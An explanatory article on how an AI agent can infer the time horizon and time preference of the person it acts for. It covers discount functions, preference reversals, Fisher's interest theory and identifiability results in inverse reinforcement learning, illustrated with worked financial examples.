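# Inferring a principal's time horizon when an AI agent acts on their behalf

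## What an agent has to know about its principal's time horizon

An AI agent is a system that chooses, recommends or acts for someone else, and the person or group it serves is its principal. Most of an agent's work involves outcomes that arrive at different times, such as returns on savings, the early side effects and later benefits of a treatment, or a cheap repair now versus an expensive one next year. To weigh these outcomes, the agent needs a time horizon, which is how far ahead outcomes count in the decision and how much weight they get. Principals seldom state one. Economists call such trade-offs intertemporal choice and have studied them since the nineteenth century. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, uses much of the same mathematics.

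Suppose a person gives an agent $20,000 and tells it only to look after the money. Suppose also that a savings account pays 4 per cent a year, and that a share fund returns 7 per cent a year on average but can lose 30 per cent in a bad year. If the money is the deposit on a house the person plans to buy in two years, the account will hold $21,632 by then. The fund will hold about $22,900 on average, or about $1,270 more. But one average year followed by one bad year would leave $14,980, and the person probably couldn't buy the house.

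If the same money is retirement savings for thirty years, the account grows to about $64,900 and the fund, on average, to about $152,200. Even a 30 per cent fall just before retirement would leave about $106,600 in the fund. The fund therefore suits the retirement saver, although the house buyer, who gave the same instruction, is better served by the account. An agent that picks either investment without asking about the horizon or saying which one it assumed is acting on an assumption that the principal has had no chance to correct.

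### Date of need, time preference and planning depth

In this case the agent lacks a date of need, the date by which the principal must have the money, result or benefit. The agent could know how patient the principal is without knowing this date. Patience concerns time preference, meaning how much less an outcome is worth to the principal because it comes later. A very patient person may still need a deposit in two years, and a pension may stay locked for thirty years however impatient its owner is.

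*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) distinguishes the two terms in its title. "Time discounting" covers any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt that it will arrive and the chance that one's tastes will change. "Time preference" covers only the wish to have utility (roughly, satisfaction or well-being) now instead of later. The distinction is useful to an agent in practice. If a client values next year's payment less because she doubts that it will come, a guarantee restores its value to her, but it won't change a simple wish to have things sooner.

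Planning depth is how many steps ahead a decision maker computes, regardless of its goals. A chess player who looks three moves ahead still wants to win at move forty. Researchers in reinforcement learning formally separate planning depth from goals. In *POMRL* (2022), an agent estimates how its world works from limited data. One discount factor measures how good its decisions are, and the agent may plan with a lower one. A lower planning factor works best while data are scarce, because long plans based on a rough model go wrong. The best factor rises as data accumulate, but the agent's goals stay the same. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines an "effective planning window" as the smallest number of steps of lookahead that guarantees optimal choices in a given task, which depends on the task and not on anyone's patience.

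Confusing these quantities leads to identifiable mistakes. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) tested for one of them with 960 investment prompts. Each offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Where the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month option could deliver in time, so even a principal who did not discount the future should have taken it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, chose the ten-year option 47 to 53 per cent of the time. The order of the options affected its choices, but the size of the reward had almost no effect. Several larger models, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose coherently 95 to 100 per cent of the time. So did the Claude family, although its smaller members relied on a crude two-way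 rule that broke down at longer horizons. A capable model can evidently respect a date of need when the prompt contains one, but the prompt in the $20,000 case does not.

The opposite mistake is to treat impatience as a sign that the principal will need the money soon. An agent might see its principal pay extra for next-day delivery every week, conclude that the principal has a short horizon, and keep the retirement money in the savings account. On the figures above, that costs the principal about $87,000 on average. Wanting parcels quickly has no bearing on when a person will stop working, and past choices are weak evidence anyway because they reflect need, habit and miscalculation as well as patience.

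An observer can also misjudge an agent's time horizon because the agent plans badly. *CEO-Bench* (2026) tests language model agents by having them manage the finances of a simulated business. In one experiment, it cut the run to 50 days, a tenth of the usual length, and the agents had to maximise cash over that period. No model finished with more cash than it started with. Someone who saw only the shrinking balance might have thought the agents were investing for a distant pay-off, when they were pursuing a short-term goal and doing it badly.

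### Three ways to write down time preference

A discount function D(t) gives the weight a decision maker places now on one unit of value that arrives after a delay t, with D(0) = 1. Most of the literature uses one of three forms.

Paul Samuelson introduced the exponential form in a 1937 article. It sets D(t) = δ^t, where δ, the discount factor, is the share of value that survives each period of delay. With δ = 0.99 a month, a dollar a year away is worth 88.6 cents. The discount rate ρ expresses this as an interest rate, with δ = 1/(1 + ρ). Here it is a little over 1 per cent a month, or 12.8 per cent a year. Earlier economists had explained saving by several motives, such as self-restraint, concern for heirs and the uncertainty of life, and Samuelson combined them into one number. Frederick and colleagues recount that he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way,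 and that he disavowed any connection with welfare. An agent that fits a δ to its principal's choices and then treats it as a measure of the principal's good is assuming a connection that Samuelson rejected.

Under the exponential form, unlike the others, a plan made today still looks right tomorrow. Viewed from an earlier date t, a benefit at date s has weight δ^(s−t), and one that comes τ periods later has weight δ^(s+τ−t). The ratio of the second weight to the first is δ^τ, which doesn't depend on t, so the passage of time doesn't change how the two benefits compare. According to *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016), the exponential is the only discount function that keeps choices consistent in this way, among those that depend only on the length of the delay.

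A constant discount rate fits experiments with pigeons and people poorly, since both seem to discount a short delay more steeply, per unit of time, than a long one. Richard Herrnstein in 1981 and James Mazur in 1987 proposed a hyperbolic discount function instead, D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), in which a larger k means greater impatience. The discount rate at delay t is k/(1 + kt). With k = 0.2 a month, the rate starts at 20 per cent a month and falls to about 6 per cent a month after a year.

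David Laibson wanted a discount function that was just as steep early on but that economists could still handle mathematically. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Laibson (1997) adopted a function that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had devised in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next. The function, which he called quasi-hyperbolic, gives weight 1 to anything immediate and weight βδ^t to anything t periods away, with β below 1. The factor β captures present bias, the extra weight people put on the immediate present, and δ is the ordinary discount factor for each period of delay.

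The table shows what a dollar is worth today under each function, with illustrative monthly parameters.

| Discount function | No delay | 1 month | 12 months | 24 months | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.8, δ = 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

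It is unclear which discount curve describes people best. Across the studies that Frederick and colleagues collected, estimated discount rates fall as the delay grows, but this pattern disappeared when they left out studies with horizons of a year or less. That favours a curve that drops early and then declines at a steady rate, roughly like Laibson's. But they also describe an experiment in which Daniel Read asked about a 24-month period and, separately, about each of its three eight-month parts. His subjects discounted each part at about the same rate, and they discounted more in total across the three parts than over the 24 months as a whole. This suggests that part of the apparent hyperbola comes from how finely the questioner divides the period.

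Some of the curve may reflect uncertainty about whether a reward will arrive, rather than impatience. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada et al., 2019) builds on a result of the biologist Peter Sozou. If a promised reward faces a known, constant risk of falling through, its chance of surviving t periods has the form γ^t, and a decision maker with no time preference should discount exponentially. If the risk is constant but unknown, and the decision maker's beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, then averaging over those beliefs gives exactly 1/(1 + kt). Intuitively, a promise that has already held for a year is probably safe, so waiting another day adds little risk.

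### How a preference reverses

Present bias makes people overturn their own plans, as the quasi-hyperbolic function shows. Suppose a principal with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99 a month has to choose between $100 and $110 one month later.

If the $100 is available today, it counts in full. The $110 is worth 0.8 × 0.99 × 110, or 87.1, so the principal takes the $100.

If both payments are delayed by a year, the $100 in 12 months is worth 0.8 × 0.99^12 × 100, or 70.9, and the $110 in 13 months is worth 0.8 × 0.99^13 × 110, or 77.2, so the principal prefers to wait for the $110.

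When the $100 is a year away and the $110 a month later, β shrinks both sums equally and cancels out, so the 10 per cent gain outweighs the discount of about 1 per cent for the extra month. After a year, the $100 is available immediately and β reduces only the $110, so the preference switches to the $100. With these parameters, the same reversal occurs for any later payment between about $101 and $126. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.99 would still value the $110 at $108.90 when the $100 became available, and so would wait in both cases. A β of 0.8 is not extreme. Cohen and colleagues report estimates near 0.5 from household saving and borrowing, and between 0.5 and 0.9 from the job searches of low-paid and better-paid workers.

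An agent can receive contradictory instructions when its principal's preferences change as a payoff gets closer. Suppose that in January the principal can choose between $100 in twelve months and $110 in thirteen, and asks the agent to arrange for the $110. When the next January comes, the principal wants the $100 instead. Neither request is a mistake, and a discount function doesn't determine which one the agent should follow.

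The classic experiments may overstate how often this happens. Frederick and colleagues point out that subjects made both choices on the same day, preferring $100 now to $110 tomorrow but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. The experiments didn't check a month later whether the subjects had changed their minds, and the prediction that they would assumes that only the delay matters, not the calendar date. Doubt about payment can produce the same pair of answers. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million, but many of them would wait the extra day if the choice were between day 365 and day 366.

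### The effective horizon of a learning agent

Reinforcement learning has its own discount factor, usually written γ, and a program trained this way maximises the sum of its future rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. Changing γ alone can change what the program does. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where one branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The branch's discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², which is zero at γ = 0, rises to 12.5 at γ = 0.5, and returns to zero at γ = 1. A learner with an intermediate γ takes that branch. Learners with a very low or very high γ take the other one, because a very low γ gives the gain little weight and a very high γ counts the loss almost in full.

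A common rule of thumb converts γ into an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so a discounted stream carries as much total weight as that many undiscounted steps. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) applies the formula to portfolios, where γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 trading days for an agent that rebalances daily, and γ = 0.95 gives 20 weeks for one that rebalances weekly.

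Both of those come to less than five months, which is too short for either version of the $20,000 case. At γ = 0.99 a day, a dollar that arrives in two years (about 504 trading days) counts for about six-tenths of a cent today. Fedus and colleagues note that γ also affects how stably a program learns, and that researchers have taken to tuning it as a technical setting, so a γ of 0.99 may not reflect anyone's view about the money. A developer who copies the value from another project accidentally sets the horizon the agent uses for the principal.

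To work out its principal's time horizon, an agent has to know the length of a time step as well as the discount factor γ. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) fixes the physical window first, then sets γ so that the number of steps, 1/(1 − γ), equals the window divided by the length of a step. Steps of 10 time units and a window of 100 give γ = 0.9. By the same rule, a thirty-year window needs γ ≈ 0.9972 if the agent acts monthly, and a higher value if it acts daily.

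Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ = 0.99, the rule of thumb gives a horizon of 100 steps, but about 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps that covers all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight. For this kind of discounting, that number is log ε / log γ, rounded up. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, it is 299 steps, about three times the rule of thumb.

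A developer cannot encode a date of need by adjusting the discount factor γ. Suppose an agent that acts monthly is managing savings for a house deposit due in 24 months, and the developer gives it a 24-month effective horizon, so that γ = 0.958. The agent then values a dollar next month at 96 cents, a dollar on the day of the purchase at 36 cents, and a dollar one month too late at 34.5 cents. But the buyer only needs the money to arrive by the day of the purchase. Arriving earlier makes it no more useful, and arriving later makes it useless, so the developer has to specify the deadline explicitly.

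### When the market rate replaces the principal's patience

An agent can ignore its principal's time preference in one large class of decisions. The argument goes back to the economist Irving Fisher's *The Theory of Interest* (1930), which gives the example of a landowner with three possible uses for a plot. Farming yields $450 a year forever. Forestry yields nothing for two years, $300 in the third year, $400 in the fourth, and $500 a year after that. A mine yields $2,000 in the first year, $200 less each year after that, and nothing after the tenth year. At 5 per cent interest, the present values (what each stream would fetch today) are $9,000 for farming, $8,820 for forestry, and $9,110 for the mine.

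Fisher concludes that patient and impatient owners should both mine the land, so long as they can borrow and lend freely at 5 per cent. An owner who wants a level income can lend out $1,544.50 of the mine's first-year income of $2,000, somewhat less the next year, and so on, and receive $455.50 a year for ever, against $450 from farming. An owner who prefers income that rises later, as it does with forestry, can lend still more at the start and receive $516 a year from the fifth year, against $500 from forestry. Whatever pattern of spending the owner prefers, mining pays for a larger version of it. The owner can therefore choose the use with the highest present value at the market rate, then borrow or lend to suit their own patience, which has no bearing on the first choice. The best use does change with the interest rate: farming comes out ahead at 4½ per cent, and forestry at 4 per cent.

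People often ignore that they can spend from savings while they wait for a larger payment, and an agent that imitates them will cost them money. Frederick and colleagues describe someone with several thousand dollars in a bank account at 4 per cent who would still take $100 today over $150 in a year. A good agent would accept the $150 and withdraw $100 from the account for the principal to spend today. A year later, the principal has $104 less in the account but receives $150, and so is $46 better off. The preference for $100 now was real, but it was about spending, and the account could satisfy it.

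Fisher acknowledged that his conditions are strict. The owner must be able to borrow and lend without limit, at one rate and without risk. Even the date when the owner needs money would then not matter, because he could always borrow against later income. The date does matter for the house deposit, because shares may be down in the month of the purchase and few lenders will cover a missing deposit. Fisher's own example of these conditions failing is an owner, of the kind people called "land poor", whose whole wealth is young forests. If he cannot borrow against future income, he must "starve or give up some of his holdings", however high their present value.

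Real households usually pay more to borrow than they earn on savings, so patience matters again when an offer's return lies between the two rates. Say an employer offers $20,000 now or $22,000 in a year, a return of 10 per cent, while savings earn 4 per cent and credit cards charge 20. A principal with ample savings should wait and draw on them in the meantime. One who owes $20,000 on cards should take the money now and clear the debt, which would otherwise grow to $24,000. If a principal has neither savings nor debts and wants a car this year, neither rate settles the choice, and the agent has to know how much extra money would make the year's wait worthwhile to them.

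A principal's patience can also change with their circumstances. Cohen and colleagues describe a study by Erin Krupka and Melvin Stephens of 1,194 people who were asked repeatedly in the early 1970s about receiving money sooner or later. People demanded a smaller return for waiting when their finances improved. An agent that had recorded such a person as impatient during a hard year would have mistaken the effect of their finances for a lasting trait.

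Fisher's argument mostly doesn't apply outside money, because people can't lend or borrow healthy years or free afternoons. When an agent helps a principal decide whether to have an operation now or in the spring, or whether to do a tedious task early or late in the week, the choice affects when the principal experiences the benefits and burdens, and no loan can change that timing afterwards. The agent also can't safely apply a discount rate inferred from the principal's financial choices. Cohen and colleagues find that experiments with food and other direct rewards commonly imply steeper discounting than experiments with money, and more of the especially steep discounting over short delays that leads people to reverse their preferences.

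## Inferring the horizon from what the principal has done

An agent that can read its principal's bank statements, calendar or purchase history can try to infer the principal's preferences from the choices those records show. Machine learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, because it infers the reward from behaviour. Economists call their version structural estimation. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) lists its uses in studies of education, job changes, retirement and fertility.

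The two fields are solving the same problem. Both assume that a person in some situation picks an action, gets a reward (economists say utility) and moves to a new situation, and that the person weighs future rewards with a discount factor. Given the reward and the discount factor, a researcher can compute what the person will do. The inverse problem is to find the reward and the discount factor from what the person did. Identification is the question of whether unlimited data could single out one answer, which is usually not possible for the discount factor.

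### Why the same choices fit different horizons

Suppose a principal has a free weekend. A trip to the beach is worth 10 to them straight away, and a short course is worth some amount b one month later. They go to the beach. If γ is their monthly discount factor, the agent can conclude that γ × b is less than 10, but it knows neither γ nor b. The principal may be patient and the course not worth much, with γ = 0.9 and b = 11, making the course worth 9.9 today, or they may be impatient and the course valuable, with γ = 0.5 and b = 19, making it worth 9.5.

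Suppose a longer course comes up, worth twice as much but three months away. For the patient principal, it counts for 22 × 0.9³, or 16.0, which easily beats another 10 at the beach. For the impatient one, it counts for 38 × 0.5³, or 4.75, which is less than the 10 from the beach. The agent has to recommend one or the other, and it couldn't work out which by observing the original choice for a hundred more weekends.

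Real people aren't so consistent, and how often they choose something carries information about how strongly they prefer it. Most of the research assumes that people pick each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that they usually choose the better option but sometimes don't. Under this rule, the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference in their values. Say a principal studies on 80 per cent of evenings and rests on the others. The odds are 4 to 1, so studying must be worth log 4, or about 1.39, more than resting. All of these principals would behave that way:

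| Discount factor per step | Value of studying now, compared with resting | Benefit one step later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | irrelevant | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 4.77 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | −1 | 2.65 | 1.39 |

In the top row, the principal enjoys studying and gives no thought to the future. In the other two rows, they dislike studying and do it for the result.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this happens in general. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the person takes action a in situation s, and let λ measure how random their choices are. Pick any discount factor from 0 up to (but not including) 1, and assign to each situation any number v(s) as the total value the person expects from there on. Then exactly one reward function reproduces the observed behaviour:

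f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next situation)

Because the formula works for every discount factor γ, a researcher can't infer γ from the behaviour. There are more unknowns than the data can determine. With 10 situations and 5 actions in each, there are 50 rewards to find, but the probabilities of the actions in each situation add up to 1, so the data supply only 40 independent numbers. That leaves 10 quantities free even when the researcher knows γ.

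Economists reached this conclusion much earlier. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) credit Charles Manski with pointing out in 1993 that choices can't reveal both the discount factor and the payoffs unless the researcher restricts the form of the payoffs. Abbring (2020) traces the formal results to John Rust in 1994 and to Magnac and Thesmar, and adds that empirical researchers therefore usually fix the discount factor themselves. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning do the same, sometimes without stating it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that a popular family of maximum-entropy methods implicitly treats the observed person as myopic. An agent built on such a method would put every principal in the top row of the table, and would infer that someone who saves hard for a house enjoys saving.

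The differences between the rows of the table matter to an agent when circumstances change. If the exam is postponed by a year, the principal in the top row will carry on studying, and the other two may stop. An agent that only has to repeat what its principal already does can ignore these differences, because all three principals spend their evenings the same way.

The data behind today's assistants have a similar gap. Developers fine-tune language models on human judgments about which of two responses is better. Under the standard model of those judgments, people compare the total reward within each response. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, observe that in the best-known applications each item compared is a single step. The discounted total is then γ⁰ times one reward, which is the same for every discount factor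 γ, so no number of comparisons can reveal γ. They propose that people instead judge how far each choice falls short of the best available decision. That shortfall includes future consequences, and they prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind would recover a reward and a discount factor that lead to the right decisions. The proof relies on people recognising the best decision, and it is doubtful that they can do so when choosing a pension.

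### Restrictions that pin down the discount factor

To infer more, the researcher has to assume something about the reward. The most useful assumption for time preference is an exclusion restriction, under which two situations give the same utility now but differ in what comes later. If the person behaves differently in the two situations, the difference in what comes later must be the reason.

Rebates make a simple example. Suppose a principal sometimes bothers to claim them. The form is equally tedious each time and the rebate is always worth 10 on arrival, but some companies pay after one month and others after two. The principal claims 71 per cent of the one-month rebates and 50 per cent of the two-month ones. In log odds that is a difference of 0.9, and the tedium cancels out, which leaves

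10γ − 10γ² = 0.9

This equation has two solutions, γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1. The extra month hardly matters to a very patient principal, because both payments count almost in full, or to a very impatient one, because neither payment counts for much. Both solutions also fit the overall claim rates if the patient principal finds the form very tedious (a cost of 8.1) and the impatient one barely minds it (a cost of 0.1).

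*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) shows that, in general, each exclusion restriction yields an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. The equation has a finite number of solutions but may have more than one, so one restriction may not be enough to determine the discount factor, although economists had commonly supposed it would be. The data can also show that a restriction is wrong. In the rebate example, the left-hand side never exceeds 2.5, so a difference of 4 in the log odds would mean that something besides the payment date differed between the two kinds of rebate.

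A third payment date would distinguish the two principals. If some companies paid after three months, the patient principal would claim about 31 per cent of those rebates and the impatient one about 48 per cent.

Present bias adds another unknown. With quasi-hyperbolic weights of βδ^t, the gap between one-month and two-month rebates becomes 10βδ(1 − δ), and many pairs of β and δ give the same gap. But the gap between two-month and three-month rebates is 10βδ²(1 − δ), so dividing the later gap by the earlier one gives δ, and β follows. This agrees with the general result in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) that finding both factors takes at least two exclusion restrictions. According to the paper, real applications should offer more than two, because a variable that affects the future but not present utility usually takes several values.

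Researchers can also do the reverse and infer people's goals from known discount factors. Suppose the agent knows that the principal who studies on 80 per cent of evenings has a discount factor of 0.9. A second person with the same tastes and a known discount factor of 0.5 studies on 58 per cent of evenings, which is a log odds of 0.32. The difference between their log odds, 1.06, must equal (0.9 − 0.5) times the later benefit, so the benefit is about 2.7 and the immediate disutility of studying is about 1.

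Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove more generally that if two people share a reward but have different known discount factors, or face sufficiently different environments, their behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect their choices. The observer must know how actions lead to outcomes and how random the choices are, and the two decision problems must differ enough that only one reward, up to that constant, fits both people's behaviour. When the problems barely differ, small errors in the estimated behaviour cause large errors in the inferred reward.

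The result depends on knowing the discount factors. If the agent had wrongly believed that the second person's discount factor was 0.7, it would have inferred a benefit of 5.3 and a cost of 3.4. These numbers fit both people's behaviour perfectly, so the agent could not have detected its mistake from the data.

### Several people with one goal and different horizons

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, try to avoid the need for known discount factors by observing several people, whom they call experts. They assume that the experts want the same thing but discount the future differently. One of their examples is intensive care, where some teams take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others. They attribute the more aggressive practice to a smaller discount factor, because it prioritizes the immediate change in the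 patient's state.

Their simpler method extends a classic technique for one expert with a known discount factor. The technique looks for a reward under which the expert's action in every situation is at least as good as the alternatives. Many rewards qualify, including one that is the same everywhere, which makes every action equally good. The technique therefore picks the reward that gives the largest total margin between the expert's action and the next best one, with a penalty for complicated rewards.

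The obvious extension adds up the margins over all the experts and also searches over their discount factors. Yao and colleagues show that this method can fail by giving several experts the same discount factor. Two people with the same reward and the same discount factor face the same decision problem. If they act differently, the model can only treat those actions as equally good, without showing why the experts differ.

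Their method excludes such solutions as follows:

1. Propose a set of discount factors, all different.
2. Find the situations in which some reward makes each expert's action strictly better than the alternatives. If two experts can't be told apart in any situation, reject the set.
3. Among the rewards that pass, choose the one that makes the smallest of these margins as large as possible.
4. Score the result and propose a better set. A search procedure called Bayesian optimisation picks the next candidate, because with three experts and steps of 0.01 there are about a million combinations to try.

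A second method handles experts who choose with some randomness. With a single expert and a known discount factor, researchers can look for the reward that makes the observed behaviour most likely. Yao and colleagues prove that this can fail when the discount factors are unknown, because the best-scoring answer may not reproduce what the experts did. Their method instead checks, for each proposed set of discount factors, whether any reward reproduces all the experts' behaviour.

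Identifying the discount factors depended on having enough experts. Yao and colleagues built three small artificial tasks and simulated three experts in each. When they searched over possible discount factors, only the true ones had a reward that explained all three experts. With two experts in the simplest task, every pair of discount factors had a reward that fitted perfectly, as in the studying example, and about 40 per cent of those rewards carried over badly to new tasks. Each additional expert adds more equations than unknowns, so with enough experts no reward fits the wrong discount factors.

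Even with three experts, the simpler method recovered only the order of the discount factors, not their values. In one task it estimated roughly 0, 0.35 and 1, which ranks the experts correctly but would be useless for deciding whether one of them should wait three months. A company whose assistant serves many people might still use such a ranking to learn which of them are more patient, but it would have to assume that they all want the same thing. That assumption is plausible for doctors who share a treatment goal, and much less so for customers whose spending differs because one has children and another collects guitars.

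### Separating patience from attitude to risk

An agent that manages money usually observes one client and must infer both the client's attitude to risk and their patience. *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (Cao, Wu and Xu, 2024) studies this problem for robo-advisers, which are automated investment managers. The client in the paper's model divides wealth between a safe bond and a risky share, and decides how much to spend over time. The client's discounting need not be exponential, so it can, for instance, give extra weight to the years when a child goes to college.

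The client's investments and spending reveal different things. One of the paper's examples is a client who spends nothing until a fixed end date and whose utility from final wealth x is x^θ/θ, where a lower θ means more aversion to risk. If shares return μ a year on average with volatility σ, and the bond returns r, the client's best share of wealth to hold in the risky asset is

α = (μ − r) / (σ²(1 − θ))

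With returns of 7 and 4 per cent and a volatility of 25 per cent, a client who holds 96 per cent in shares must have a θ of 0.5. Neither the discount factor nor the end date appears in the formula. This client would hold the same portfolio with two years to go or with thirty, so the portfolio gives the agent no information about the horizon. (The house buyer with $20,000 is different, because they need a particular sum and this utility function contains no such target.)

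Spending does carry information about the client's horizon. A client who plans well spends up to the point where one more dollar spent today is worth as much as a dollar kept for later. Cao, Wu and Xu prove that investments and spending together determine both the utility functions and the discounting, apart from changes of scale that affect no decision. Their conditions are demanding, because the observer must know how the market behaves and see the client's complete plan, which is what the client would hold and spend at every level of wealth and at every date. A bank statement shows only what the client spent at the wealth they actually had on each date. The plan must also vary smoothly, and the observer must be able to infer the client's wealth from their spending.

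Cao, Wu and Xu propose a simpler procedure for practical use, which assumes exponential discounting and a utility function with a few unknown parameters. The program starts with a guess at the discount factor and the utility parameters. It computes how a client with those preferences would behave, then how probable the client's actual decisions would be. It adjusts each number slightly to make those decisions more probable, and repeats. They prove that the process would stay at the true preferences if it reached them, and that nearby the probability surface curves downwards or is flat. A search that starts close by should therefore do well, unless it meets a flat direction, where several combinations of values fit equally well. The proof doesn't cover searches that start far away.

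In tests on simulated clients, the procedure found the right answer. For a client who both spent and invested, it recovered a discount factor of 0.3 and the correct utility parameter within 100 rounds. For one who only invested, it took up to 1,500 rounds because, the researchers explain, such a client wants more wealth however patient they are. But the researchers generated these clients from the same model that the program was fitting, and started the search for the discount factor between 0.1 and 0.2. Real clients forget to rebalance, inherit money and panic, and the tests don't show how accurate the estimates would be for them.

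### When the principal is present-biased

So far the observed person has stuck to their plans. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses a gym example to examine people who don't. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later is worth 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At home, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3, or 1, so it beats doing nothing. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2, or −1, so going home is better.

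What the person does depends on how they deal with this conflict. A resolute person follows the original plan and exercises. A naive person doesn't foresee the change of heart, so joins and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees it and never joins. All three have the same goals and discount function.

An agent that ignores present bias will misread both the sophisticated person and the naive one. The sophisticated person's bank statement shows no gym payments, just like that of someone with no interest in fitness. The naive person pays for a membership and doesn't use it. A consistent planner would do this on purpose only if they valued the membership itself, so the agent might decide that this principal likes being a member and renew it every year.

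Skalse and Abate then ask what an observer could learn if they already knew the person's discount function and how the person handled the conflict. Choices reveal how the actions in each situation compare, but not the overall level of value in that situation, so many rewards remain possible. These rewards often lead to the same best plan under exponential discounting, but they can lead to different plans under other kinds. In nearly any task that ends within a limited number of steps, and for any true reward, another reward produces the same behaviour but a different best plan for a consistent planner, unless that planner discounts the first step of delay exactly as the observed person does. An agent that wants to help a present-biased principal act as they would without the bias therefore can't work out what to do from behaviour alone.

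The theorem proves that a misleading reward exists, but not how plausible that reward is. Background knowledge may rule it out. For example, few people buy gym memberships because they enjoy paying for them, and an agent that starts by assuming this can learn a lot from an unused membership.

Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman took this approach in 2015, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their program simulates how many possible people would plan, varying what they like, what they believe, how steeply they discount and whether they are naive or sophisticated. It assigns higher probability to those whose simulated choices match the observed ones. In their main example, someone walking past restaurants to a vegetarian café gives in to a doughnut shop along the route, even though another branch of the shop was closer to where they started. A person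 who had wanted doughnuts all along would have gone to the closer branch. Stopping at the farther one suggests that they set out for the café and succumbed to temptation, while taking a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop suggests that they saw the temptation coming. Volunteers who judged the same kinds of behaviour also explained them by such lapses. Skalse and Abate note that this work doesn't formally establish how much of a person's reward the method can recover.

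The program can only find the biases that its designers put in. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that an agent can't learn people's biases from their behaviour without making assumptions. Behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how they turn wants into actions, and different combinations can produce the same behaviour. The gym member who never goes may want to be fit and be naive about temptation. They may be perfectly rational and have wanted to pay and stay at home. They may even want the opposite of what they did and be reliably bad at getting it. More data won't separate these explanations, because each of them predicts everything the person does. Preferring the simplest doesn't help either, because the absurd ones are about as simple as the sensible one. The inference of Evans and colleagues works because they assumed that people plan sensibly apart from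 a few familiar weaknesses. That assumption is reasonable, but it has to come from knowledge of people in general and not from the principal's own record.

### What would settle it for a real assistant

An assistant that reads a principal's spending or calendar has less evidence than any of these theorems assume. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch assume the observer can watch the person in every situation an unlimited number of times, but most people buy a house once or twice and retire once. The record also omits the options the principal rejected, so a payment for a beach trip doesn't show that the alternative was a course. Because the record is worst at covering the decisions with the longest horizons, the assistant has to look for the few observations that distinguish the principal's patience from their tastes.

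Choices involving different delays give the most direct evidence of the horizon. Suppose the principal who chose the beach over the short course later gives up another such weekend for the course that is worth twice as much in three months. The first choice means that γb is below 10, and the second that 2γ³b is above 10. Both can hold only if γ² is more than one half, so the monthly discount factor must be above about 0.71, whatever the course is worth. The assistant would have learned much less from a refusal, because an impatient principal might refuse, but so might a patient one who places little value on the course.

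Changes in timing that the principal didn't choose are also useful, because they act as exclusion restrictions. An employer may move a bonus from December to February, or a shop may start delivering in three weeks instead of one. If the principal then works fewer extra shifts or cancels the order, the delay is a likely reason, since the bonus and the goods haven't changed. The assistant has to check that nothing else changed either. A late tax refund can leave a principal short of cash, and if they spend less that month, it is because they have less money, not because they have become more patient. A single change may also fit two discount factors, as with the rebates, so the assistant needs delays of different lengths, and at least two comparisons to measure present bias.

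A stated goal helps by fixing what the principal wants. If the principal mentions that the short course would have been worth twice as much to them as the beach, then b is 20, and their choice of the beach implies a monthly discount factor below 0.5. If they had called the course only slightly better, with b at 11, the same choice would be consistent with any factor below 0.91. A goal can also come with a date by which the principal needs to meet it, which a discount factor doesn't include. A calendar entry for a meeting with a mortgage broker might reveal such a date.

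## Measuring time preference with questions

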